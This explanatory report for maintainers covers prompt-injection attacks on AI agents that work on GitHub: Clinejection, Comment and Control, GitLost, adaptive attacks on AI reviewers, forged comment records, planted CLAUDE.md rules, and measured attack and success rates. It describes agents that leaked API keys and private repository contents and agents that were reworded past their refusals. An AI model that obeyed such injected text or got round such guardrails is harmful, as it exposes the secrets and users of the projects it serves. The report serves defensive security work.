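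Two hours after the first pull request, hackerbot-claw also tried prompt injection on Datadog. It opened two issues with instructions for the Claude agent that assigns incoming issues to teams. Claude identified both as manipulation and continued its task. Hamsen and colleagues concluded that the attacker could not have reached sensitive secrets or added code to the repository even if Claude had followed the instructions.

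### Attackers who learn from the review

hackerbot-claw's changes were easy to recognize as attacks. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, tested a more patient attacker, who submits code with a security flaw and uses the reviewer's objections to improve it until the reviewer approves.

Researchers collected 159 publicly known vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed. For each one, an attacking agent opened a pull request that reintroduced the vulnerability. A reviewing agent, which could run the code, then approved the change or asked for revisions. The attacker had up to five rounds to get approval while keeping the vulnerability in the code. An attack counted as a success only if the reviewer approved the change and a separate agent showed that the approved code was still exploitable.

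In one pull request, for a package that serves files over the web, the reviewer noticed that a faulty check let visitors read files outside the intended folder. The attacker repaired the check, and the reviewer tested the repair and approved it. But the package still followed symbolic links (files that point to other files), so visitors could still read files outside the folder. The reviewer had confirmed that the problem it reported was fixed, and took this to mean the code was safe.

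To measure how much feedback helped the attacker, the researchers varied what it could see. With both agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the attacker succeeded in 19 of the 159 cases (12%) when it saw only the verdict, 25 (16%) when it also saw which lines the reviewer objected to, and 33 (21%) when it saw the full explanation. The difference between the verdict alone and the full explanation is statistically significant, but neither of the two smaller increases is significant on its own. The reviewer approved about 6% of the vulnerable changes on the first submission, before the attacker had received any feedback.

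In these tests the attacker could change only the code. When it could also rewrite the pull request's description and reply to the reviewer, it succeeded in 70 cases (44%). That figure is more relevant to a public project, where any contributor can do all three.

Real attackers may do worse or better than the attacking agent in the study. That agent knew exactly which flaw to preserve and had a working exploit for testing its revisions. The researchers had also applied to Anthropic's and OpenAI's access programs for security work, and they started a new session whenever the model refused. But a real attacker can keep going for more than five rounds. The study also ends when the reviewing agent approves a change, so it doesn't measure how many of the changes a human maintainer would have caught afterwards.

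Gong and colleagues then tried stricter reviewers on the 33 attacks that had succeeded with full feedback. The default reviewer scores zero because these are the attacks it had approved:

| Reviewer | Attacks caught, of 33 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, default review | 0 | $12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, default review | 18 | $96 |
| Sonnet 5 with a conventional code scanner | 20 | $50 |
| Sonnet 5, rereading the whole change each round | 22 | $53 |
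| Sonnet 5, checking for the underlying flaw | 23 | $52 |
| Sonnet 5, with a working exploit to run | 29 | $73 |

Switching to Fable 5.1 cost the most and caught the fewest attacks. The cheaper model caught more when it had better instructions. Even so, the reviewer that looked for the underlying flaw missed ten attacks, in at least one case because it was checking for the wrong flaw. The comparison in which the reviewer had a working exploit was idealized, since maintainers don't have one for a vulnerability they don't know about. None of the reviewers rejected the genuine fixes for the same 33 vulnerabilities, but the researchers didn't test the reviewers on ordinary pull requests, where false alarms could be more common.

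Checking for the underlying flaw cost about $1.60 per pull request, compared with 36 cents for the default review. The maintainers of a small library can easily afford that for every outside contribution. At Datadog's volume, it would cost almost $16,000 a week, though ordinary changes should need fewer rounds than these attacks did.

Another option is to tell the contributor less. Gong and colleagues recommend full feedback for ordinary problems, but only a verdict once a security-sensitive problem comes up. This would make it harder for honest contributors to fix their patches. In an earlier experiment they cite, coding agents repaired 21% of their rejected patches when they got an explanation and only 8% when they got the verdict alone. A project could instead send the details to its maintainers privately and let them decide how much to pass on, but this would take up some of the time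 the agent was supposed to save.

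## Attacks on agents that read outside contributions, and how common they are

Unlike the attackers in Gong and colleagues' experiment, the one who targeted Cline, whose coding tool had about five million installs, was real. A researcher worked out how an attacker could use an issue title to tamper with a release, and tested the first step. Somebody later used a stolen token to publish a tampered release. People usually describe this as one chain of events, but the evidence comes in two parts.

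### From an issue title to the publishing tokens

Security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw in late December 2025 and published it in February as *Clinejection*. On December 21, Cline had added a workflow in which Claude gave every new issue a first response. One setting let people with no rights in the project start the agent. Without that setting, a stranger's issue could not have triggered the attack, but the agent would not have answered strangers either, which was its purpose.

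The workflow pasted the issue's title into Claude's prompt. Khan wrote a title that looked like an error message and contained an instruction to install a helper package before continuing. The package's address seemed to belong to Cline's own repository but could lead to a version in a stranger's fork. The package's installation script ran automatically, so Claude could not inspect it first. Khan tested this in a copy of the repository, using his own model key. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package every time, though he doesn't say how many times he tried.

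Removing the agent's access to the command line would have stopped the attack at this point. Khan recommends limiting a triage agent to reading files and using the few GitHub commands it needs. Allowing the runner to connect only to GitHub would not have prevented the installation, because the package came from GitHub.

An attacker who got this far could steal only the key for Anthropic's model and a token that could read the public code and write to issues. But the workflow ran on the project's main branch, so it shared a cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions. Workflows can't overwrite a cache entry, but GitHub deletes the least recently used entries when the cache exceeds 10 GB. It did this once a day until November 2025 and has done it immediately since then. An attacker could therefore fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine entries, then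 put tampered ones in their place, all within a single run.

At about 2 AM UTC, the nightly workflow would load the tampered files and run them with access to the publishing tokens. Cline could have prevented this by downloading everything again for each nightly release, as it already did for production releases. This would have added a few minutes to each nightly release.

Cline's tokens for publishing nightly versions could also publish production versions. The two marketplaces for its editor extension tie a token to a publisher, npm ties a token to a package, and Cline used the same publisher and package for both kinds of release. If Cline had used a separate publisher and package for nightly versions, a thief with the nightly tokens could have reached only the people who had chosen to test those versions.

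Khan worked out the later steps from Cline's public workflow files and didn't try them on Cline's systems. He had already used the same cache technique in reports to other projects, and had released Cacheract, a tool that automates it.

### What the intruder did

Khan reported the flaw on January 1 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He then wrote to a Cline developer, to the chief executive and again to the security address, but received only a ticket number.

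Cline's nightly workflows failed between January 31 and February 3, when a clean-up step stopped without printing anything. Khan recognized this as a sign of Cacheract, his own cache-poisoning tool. Somebody had apparently poisoned Cline's cache, perhaps with that tool. Khan considers the triage agent the most obvious way in but says the route is unclear. Cline describes what an attacker could have done with an issue title but doesn't identify an issue that did it. The usual account, that the attacker fooled Claude with an issue title, is therefore likely but unproven.

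These first traces appeared thirty days after Khan's report. If Cline had read the report and switched off the workflow in that time, it would probably have kept the intruder out. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes of Khan going public on February 9.

Cline then replaced its publishing tokens but deleted the wrong npm token, so the exposed one kept working. Cline's *Post-mortem* explains that staff had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one. On February 10 an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline that still worked. Khan passed this on, and Cline answered the next day that it had revoked everything, which testing the old token would have disproved.

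On February 17 somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was a script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program unrelated to Cline. The editor extensions were not affected. About eight hours later Cline published a clean version and revoked the right token. By then version 2.3.0 had been downloaded roughly 4,000 times, according to StepSecurity's figure in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Automated builds also download packages, so the number of people affected is uncertain. Anyone who had switched off installation scripts, as some of the Hacker News commenters had, would not have got OpenClaw.

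Cline calls the effect on users low, which is fair for this release. But the token would have let the intruder install any code, so users were lucky that what the intruder chose did little harm.

Cline has since removed its AI triage workflows and says that any replacement will be read-only, with no command line. In hindsight, it described the old arrangement as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". For npm, it now relies on a proof of identity that GitHub issues to the publishing workflow, which leaves no long-lived token to steal. Cline also stopped using the cache when publishing, which matters because tampered code inside the publishing workflow could still make a release without a stolen token.

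### Comment and Control

Cline had given its agent unusually broad tools. But in April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, showed that agents from the big vendors could leak secrets too (SecurityWeek, *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*). Guan called the method "Comment and Control", after the "command and control" channels through which attackers direct hijacked computers. Here the attacker uses GitHub as the channel, writing a title or comment that gets the agent to run a command and post the stolen credentials where the attacker can read them.

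Anthropic's security review agent posted its API key in a comment after reading an instruction in a pull request's title. Google's agent published its API key after researchers added text falsely labelled as trusted.

GitHub's Copilot agent was harder to attack because it had three protections outside the model: a filter on the secrets available to the agent's commands, a secret scanner, and a firewall that limited network access. Guan got past all three, according to The Register's report as copied by ThreatCluster. Teams often respond to prompt injection by putting limits around the model, and this result shows that they need to test those limits too.

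OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests from forks by default. A stranger could therefore use the pull request title attack only on projects that had changed this default, such as those using `pull_request_target`.

All three vendors paid Guan's team for the findings; Google paid $1,337. None published a security advisory or registered the flaw in the public CVE catalogue, according to Claw Times, which cites The Register. Many teams rely on automatic alerts drawn from such notices, so teams running an old version might not have heard about the problem.

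### GitLost

An agent that can read its owner's private repositories puts both those repositories and the runner's credentials at risk. Sasi Levi of the security company Noma Security demonstrated this in July 2026 with GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature that lets a team describe a workflow in ordinary sentences for an agent running on Claude or GitHub's Copilot to carry out. In *GitLost*, Levi describes a workflow that started whenever somebody assigned an issue to a person. The agent read the issue and replied with a comment. It also had read access to the organization's other repositories, including private ones.

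Levi opened an issue in a public repository that looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. After an automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched the README files (the introductory pages) of one public and one private repository and posted both in a public comment. The attacker needed no rights in the organization and no programming skill.

GitHub had guardrails against this kind of leak. Levi kept rewording the request until the word "Additionally" got the agent to answer instead of refusing. Anyone who can open issues freely can keep trying too, so a refusal protects the data only until they find a wording that works.

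People disagreed about whose fault this was. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) treated it as a configuration mistake, while The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* stressed that there was no fix in code and that GitHub had not documented the flaw. Both views are reasonable, because GitHub can't guarantee that the model will refuse every such request, but an organization can limit the agent to one repository so that it has no private code to leak.

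Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* reports that in May 2025 Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner used a public issue to make an agent leak private information. The agent reached GitHub through an official connector that gave it the same access as its user. Fourteen months later, Levi carried out a similar attack on one of GitHub's own products.

Levi's demonstration used test repositories under a Noma account. By September there was no confirmed report of anyone using GitLost in a real attack, according to *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026).

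### Forty-three attacks in 143 million items

Demonstrations can't show how often people attempt such attacks. Nakibly and Babo, who work at the security company Radware, tried to count the attempts.

They collected every public issue and pull request created on GitHub from June to September 2026, about 95 million. They added about 48 million items, including comments, from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity that goes back further but is incomplete. They then searched for text hidden in HTML comments. After they removed the standard markers that bots leave, 4.9 million items still contained hidden text.

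Two language models reduced these to 13,141 items that seemed to address an AI. The researchers excluded 7,890 of them because they contained only text from the project's own templates, which GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request, and not words the contributor had written. They reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and confirmed 2,281.

They counted a text as an attack if it tried to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests. They excluded owners' tests of their own agents and harmless probes clearly labelled as tests. This left 43 attacks in issues and pull requests, or about one in every 3.3 million items.

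The models had labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but the review by hand found that only 32 of them were. The other 11 attacks were among items the models had put in a different category. A maintainer who relied on those labels would have received about 97% false alarms and still missed a quarter of the attacks.

At the average rate, a library that gets 200 issues and pull requests a year would get about one hidden attack every 16,000 years. But attackers don't choose projects at random. Google's Gemini command-line tool had four of the 43 attacks, the first in March and the last in August. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence, and the numbers on those attacks show that about 7,300 items came in between the first and the last. The three later attacks therefore came at a rate of roughly one per 2,400 items, more than a thousand times the average. This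 is a crude estimate for one of the most frequently attacked projects, but it shows that a particular project's rate can be far from the average.

The average also includes every project without an agent. The rate among items that an agent reads could be much higher, but the study doesn't measure it.

### What the other hidden text was for

Only 2% of the confirmed items were attacks. Nakibly and Babo sorted them into four uses:

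| Use | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 (67%) | An agent claims an issue so that the others leave it alone |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 (16%) | A request that the AI reviewer write in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 (15%) | A warning not to edit the part of a form meant for a human |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 (2%) | An instruction to print the workflow's secrets |

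Coordination grew fastest, its rate rising fivefold between June and September. In one project, an agent that wants a task posts a hidden marker to claim it, waits eight seconds and rereads the discussion. The agent that posted first gets the task. Anyone who can comment could type the same marker. In ten projects, the researchers found 47 markers that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. They saw no attacker copying a project's real markers, but they didn't examine whether the agents check who wrote a marker. If the agents don't check, a stranger could approve a change by imitating the project's markers.

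Text that steers what an agent writes is mostly harmless, but it can leave people and agents working from different information. For example, a pull request for pandas-stubs, a companion to a popular data library, contained a plan for the AI that its author had marked as invisible to human reviewers. Some other text was advertising, such as a request that agents add a product's promotional header to every file they create, even in other projects.

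Maintainers use hidden text to manage the agents that contributors use. The researchers looked closely at 313 of these notes from their four-month collection. In more than half, maintainers told agents to leave a section for a person to fill in. OpenHands, for example, does this so that a human vouches for the testing. In about a third, maintainers asked agents to identify themselves. In one pull request the researchers checked, an agent had done so, naming its tool and model.

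Only 4% were traps meant to reveal agents. For example, the project opency told automated agents that it had a special process for them and asked them to add three robot emojis to the pull request's title. The emojis reveal an agent, but their absence doesn't rule one out, because the contributor may have removed the note or the agent may have ignored it. These traps will catch fewer agents as models get better at resisting hidden instructions.

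Such notes are still unusual. Three organizations wrote 69% of those in the four-month collection.

### Whom the attackers went after

Of the 43 attacks, 39 were in issues and four in pull requests. Issues are easy to use for an attack because anyone can write one in a minute and a triage agent often reads it straight away.

Nineteen attacks targeted projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the search company Elastic. Another eleven came from one account, which filed the same issue in eleven of its own repositories on one day in June and told any agent that picked up the work to star all of the account's projects first. Of the 32 attacks that did not come from this account, 19 targeted the six companies' projects.

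More than half of the 43 addressed a particular agent that the project ran, usually its triage agent. Nine named the agent's tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently read the workflow. This is easy on a public project, because the file that sets up the agent is public too.

Nineteen attacks were attempts to steal secrets. Sixteen, including the eleven requests for stars, were attempts to make the agent do some other job. In one of these, a player of a small Discord game asked for a new command and added that it should secretly award the player a million points. The game's owner had a coding agent that built features from such requests, so the player only had to describe the backdoor in plain English.

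The other eight tried to change the agent's verdict. For instance, an issue at Microsoft's agent-framework project contained a fake note saying that somebody had already reviewed it and that the triage agent must let it pass. Getting a triage agent to apply the wrong label may be enough for an attacker if that label starts a more powerful workflow.

Some of the attackers were probably security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack worked, and several targets offer rewards for reported flaws. Nakibly and Babo counted these attacks anyway, because the same services can receive real secrets.

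By November 10, only one targeted project had removed an attack. Of the 43 attacks, 34 were still online and unchanged, and seven had disappeared because the account that asked for stars had deleted its own repositories. Closing an issue leaves its text in place, so an agent that searches old issues for duplicates can still read the instructions.

The researchers also checked the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories and found only two distinct attacks, each also present in a renamed copy of its repository. One told coding agents to download a large AI training setup and run it from start to finish without asking the user. This kind of attack threatens developers who open someone else's project with an agent. A further sample of 250,000 new repositories contained no attacks.

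### The attacks against five models

Nakibly and Babo couldn't see whether the attacks had worked, so they gave all 43 to five models, which played the type of agent each attacker had targeted, such as a triage agent or reviewer. The models could request commands and comments, but the researchers recorded these requests without carrying them out.

| Model | Followed the attack | Gave no answer | Pointed out the attack |
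|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed the attacker's instructions in 19% of the attacks. It did so in four of the eight attacks that tried to change a verdict, but only four of the 19 that tried to steal secrets. Seven of its eight failures happened when it was acting as a triage agent. Projects tend to choose small, cheap models for triage because the agent runs on every new issue, so the agent targeted most often may also be the least resistant to attack.

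Opus followed none of the attacks, but it returned no answer in 22 cases, compared with six when the hidden text was removed. An attacker may therefore be able to stop an agent from doing its job even if the agent doesn't follow the attack. A missing review is a nuisance if a person notices it, and more serious if the project treats it as approval.

The researchers tested each model once on each attack and judged only its first response, so they would have missed attacks that needed several steps to succeed. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, even zero successes in 43 attempts can't rule out a true success rate of up to about 7%. The attackers also hadn't adapted their text to these models.

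### What the count leaves out

Khan's issue title, the pull request title in Comment and Control and Levi's polite request were all visible, so a count of hidden text would have missed them. If real attackers have learned from these demonstrations, many of their attempts will also be visible.

Coverage was also uneven. Comments came only from GH Archive, which in August 2026 held about 2% of the issues in the researchers' own collection. The study found no attacks in comments, but the sample was so small that it could have missed many. The archive also lacked pull request descriptions for most of the months before June. The language models that did the first sorting may have missed some attacks, and nobody could count attacks in private repositories.

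The researchers searched the titles and descriptions of pull requests but not the changed files, which is the largest gap for a team that reviews pull requests. An attacker can put instructions in those files, in a code comment, the documentation or an agent instruction file. Finding only four attacks in pull requests is therefore weak evidence that pull requests are safe. AI Now's researchers attacked agents through such files, but no comparable count exists of how often attackers do the same.

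## Whether newer models are resistant enough to rely on

When Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called it "our least prompt injectable model yet", in a post quoted by Willison (2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its stronger claim on tests in which attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios. According to the same article, OpenAI had said in December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

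Simon Jakobi was relying on this kind of progress when he told GHC's developers that recent models were increasingly resistant. But browsing the web is a different task from reviewing pull requests, and a model can do well in one setting and badly in another. A team that wants to rely on a model's resistance needs results from agents that work with code.

### Real workflows on throwaway repositories

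Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject, a program that creates a new GitHub repository, installs a real workflow and opens a pull request or issue containing an attack. Once the agent has finished, GitInject checks whether the attack worked and deletes the repository. For attacks meant to leak a token, GitInject searches the comments for it. A language model grades the reviews that an attack was meant to make misleading, and the researchers checked each of its verdicts by hand.

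Most earlier tests simulated the agent's tools, and simulations can give the wrong result. The researchers compared the results of 69 test cases in real workflows with those from three simulators. Fourteen attacks worked in the real workflows, but the best simulator, AgentDojo, missed ten of them and the other two missed all fourteen. A simulated machine doesn't contain the credentials that GitHub's download step leaves on a real runner, so when a model obeyed an instruction to read them, it found nothing and the simulator recorded a failed attack. AgentDojo also recorded success for eight attacks that real restrictions blocked.

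The researchers tried eleven attacks on workflows for agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and ran each test five times. Not every attack suited every workflow. Of the 23 combinations they could test, 15 worked on at least one model. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack. On GitHub, an attack on a given model either worked all five times or failed all five times.

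This table shows how many of the attacks worked on each model, depending on where the researchers put the instructions:

| Model | In the pull request or issue text | In an agent instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
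| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models ignored every instruction in the pull request or issue text, which supports Jakobi's claim. But when the instructions were in a file such as CLAUDE.md, seven of the nine followed them in both attacks.

### Why the instruction file works better

If the workflow downloads the stranger's version of the project, the harness loads any agent instruction file in it as guidance from the owner. Anthropic's package instructs the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md. A model that obeys the file is therefore following the harness's instructions, and it has no reliable way to detect that a stranger wrote the file.

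To check that the location made the difference, the researchers tried the same instructions in the pull request's description and in the file. They made 14 such comparisons on the seven models that had followed the file. In ten, the attack worked only from the file, and in the other four it worked from both places. They also had a model reword two of the attacks ten times each and tried the 20 versions on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of them worked from the file and none worked from the description.

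The harness can also change how well a model resists instructions in the description. On GitHub and GitLab, such instructions never got Anthropic's agent to leak a token. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the same attack worked all five times. The researchers suspect the agent there gave the description as much authority as the instruction file, but they didn't confirm this.

The planted flaw that several reviewers didn't mention was in code that protects logged-in users. Websites give each user's browser a secret token so that another site can't send requests in that user's name. The pull request added code that checked the submitted token against the right one with an ordinary comparison, which can stop at the first wrong character. The check then takes slightly longer when more of the token is right, so an attacker who measures the delay may be able to work out the token piece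 by piece. The code also included a false comment that the comparison avoided this problem.

The pull request also contained a CLAUDE.md file, which said that a separate security team reviewed such comparisons and that the reviewer should not flag them. Claude wrote that the token comparison was fine and raised only points unrelated to security. Without the file, it found the flaw. The false rule is hard to recognize because some companies do divide reviews this way.

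Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in the study, resisted the attacks by both routes, so newer models may be getting better at resisting them. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model tested, followed both instruction files. Isbarov and colleagues could not tell whether capability, training or the harness's own instructions made the difference.

Opus 4.7 did fall for one attack not counted in the table. A very long pull request description got it to produce a very long answer, which cost the project's owner $1.11, compared with 32 cents when the model refused. Training a model to refuse harmful instructions may not prevent this attack, because it can succeed if the agent just keeps working, without betraying anyone.

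### Five clean runs

Five failures in a row are weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. The researchers calculate that they are consistent with a true success rate of up to 43.4%. An attack with that success rate would fail five times in a row about 6% of the time, and one with a 20% success rate would do so about a third of the time.

A tester would need about 300 runs without a success to show with reasonable confidence that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time. GitInject typically takes one to two minutes per run, so this would take five to ten hours for each attack on each model. Even then, the tester would only have shown that this attack rarely works, and somebody could still find a better one.

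### Forged records

An attacker can give the agent false facts instead of instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks of this kind.

When an agent reads the discussion under a GitHub issue, it receives a record of each comment with fields for the author and the text. GitHub fills in the author, so the agent can reasonably trust that field. But the commenter controls the text, and can make part of it look like the end of one record and the start of another, with a maintainer named as the author. An ordinary program would treat all of this as one comment, but a language model may see two, even if the forged punctuation isn't quite right.

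The researchers used a forged comment of this kind to get coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to run malicious commands. In another attack, they forged a tool's result, and the agent merged a pull request without reviewing its code. Zubin Duggal had warned GHC's developers about similar forgeries.

Forged JSON records succeeded against the six models in the study between 31% and 43% of the time. The researchers also tested defenses against injected instructions. With those defenses in place, injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, but forged records succeeded up to 50% of the time. The defenses are meant to separate instructions from data, and a forged record is data. The agent continues its user's task but relies on a false record of who said what or which checks it has already done.

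The attacker needs to know how the agent formats its records, which is a real obstacle with some agents, but Choi and colleagues say attackers have several ways to find out. Real attackers have also tried simpler versions of the idea, such as the fake review note at Microsoft's agent-framework project.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Human attackers change their approach when something fails. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with $40,000 in prize money, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. The security company Gray Swan organized it with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer.

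Attackers succeeded against every model tested, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In coding scenarios, some of which involved reviewing pull requests, 2.5% of attempts succeeded across all the models.

The attackers could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers often lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn with the agent. They didn't test attacks spread over several turns.

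A model's general ability was a poor guide to its resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a hard science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Across all the models, the link between scores on that test and resistance was weak and not statistically significant. The researchers think the model's developer and training matter more. A team therefore can't assume that a new model resists attacks well just because it writes better code.

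The number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the attackers had not run out of ideas when the competition ended. The researchers also took the attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and tried them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% succeeded.

### The latest published scores

AI developers often publish a system card describing how they tested a new model. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5 includes results from a later set of attacks that Gray Swan collected in the same way. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The most resistant model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5%. For OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, the chance was 20.0% (Sol), 30.4% (Terra) and 43.9% (Luna).

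Terra had followed none of the 43 real attacks that Nakibly and Babo replayed, but its 30.4% result here shows that a model can resist known attacks and still be vulnerable to stronger ones. Anthropic likewise warns that fixed test sets can give a false sense of security.

For coding, Anthropic used an automated attacker that improves with practice. It had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios:

| Model, with extended reasoning | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once |
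|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 with probes | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 |

As an extra safeguard, probes check what a tool returns for signs of injected instructions before the model acts on it. Anthropic uses them in many of its products, but a team that builds its own harness should check whether it gets them.

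Opus 5 is a large improvement on Opus 4.8, but the attacker still broke about a third of the scenarios when there were no probes. The attacker had been trained on these same scenarios, which gave it an advantage over a real attacker, but it had been trained against earlier models and might have done better if it had been trained against Opus 5. The smaller Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 here but worse in the Gray Swan test, so the ranking of models depends on the test.

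Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. Other developers had published much less. In June, VentureBeat compared four companies' safety documents and found that Anthropic gave injection results for four kinds of agent use, OpenAI for one and Google for none. Meta gave results from AgentDojo, one of the simulators that missed real attacks in GitInject. A team choosing a Gemini model at that point had to rely on outsiders' tests or run its own.

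In *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*, the outside tester veganmosfet (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 to summarize a repository that contained only a simple README. In some runs, the agent executed untrusted code without asking. It did so less often than Opus 4.8, and in two of ten runs it looked more closely at the code and refused.

### A thousand attempts at 0.1%

Suppose an attack on a very resistant model succeeds only 0.1% of the time, and the attacker can try 1,000 times. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, the chance that all of them fail is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

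0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

If each attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 3,000 attempts, the chance is about 95%. Keeping it to 1% over 1,000 attempts would require a model that fails only about once in 100,000.

A thousand attempts on one project would probably attract attention, so an attacker could instead make one attempt on each of 1,000 projects. Each project's risk would be 0.1%, which might reassure its maintainer, but the attacker would still have a 63% chance of getting into at least one of them.

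Real attempts aren't fully independent, though. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for that model after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and Anthropic's card gives them for later models after 1 and 15. The single-attempt rate can be used to predict the others:

| Model | One attempt | More attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
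| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

Attackers do worse than the simple calculation predicts, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. The coding results for Opus 5, where about 45 of 8,000 attempts succeeded, also suggest this. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, attackers would have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but they broke only 13. A team therefore can't tell from the average whether its own workflow would almost never fail or would fail repeatedly.

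Cline's workflow was apparently one of the easier targets. In Adnan Khan's tests on a copy of it, Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, installed his package every time, probably because installing it looked like a reasonable step towards dealing with the issue.

Cline couldn't see those tests. An attacker can copy any public workflow and make the first 999 attempts in private. When the competition's researchers reran attacks that had worked on Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. An attacker who has practiced may need only one or two attempts on the real project, so neither a low average success rate nor a limit on the number of pull requests would give much protection.

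### What a team can count on

Choosing a resistant model is still worthwhile, especially for triage, where teams are tempted to use the cheapest one. The gap between Luna (43.9%) and Opus 5 (2.0%) is large enough that choosing the more resistant model would stop many attackers who copy a known attack without rehearsing it. A project should test the model in its own workflow and repeat the test when it changes the model or the harness, since Isbarov and colleagues found that either can change the result.

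Suppose the date library uses a resistant model and gets 200 outside contributions a year. If 20 of them are attacks and each has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 2%. The maintainers could reasonably accept that risk if the worst result were a wrong label or a leaked model key with a low spending limit. They would have much less reason to accept it if the agent could reach the token for publishing releases, because a single success could affect everyone who installs the library.

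## Deciding which contributions an agent may process

The maintainers of the date library can let an agent process some pull requests and not others. They can ask who wrote a contribution, who starts the agent, which files the change touches, what the agent may do with the code, and whether its verdict counts towards merging. Asking the questions in that order helps, because an early answer can make a later question easier to answer. For example, if the agent only sees colleagues' work, the maintainers can be more relaxed about letting it run the tests.

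### Who wrote it

An agent that handles only members' pull requests reads little outside code, but it gives maintainers no help with strangers' contributions, which are the ones they know least about. A tempting compromise is to trust outsiders who have contributed before.

GitHub applies this compromise to workflows. In April 2021, it began requiring someone with write access to approve workflow runs for first-time contributors, mainly because people had been using pull requests to mine cryptocurrency on its machines (GitHub, 2021). The maintainer looks at the pull request and then lets the workflow run. GitHub deletes runs that wait more than 30 days for approval, according to its *Approving workflow runs from forks*.

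Public projects can make this rule looser or stricter. Guideflow's *How to require approval for fork pull request workflows from first-time contributors* shows how to select the loosest setting:

| Who needs approval | Whose workflows start without it |
|---|---|
| First-time contributors who are new to GitHub | Anyone with an established account |
| First-time contributors (the default) | Anyone who has already had a change accepted |
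| All external contributors | Only the project's own people |

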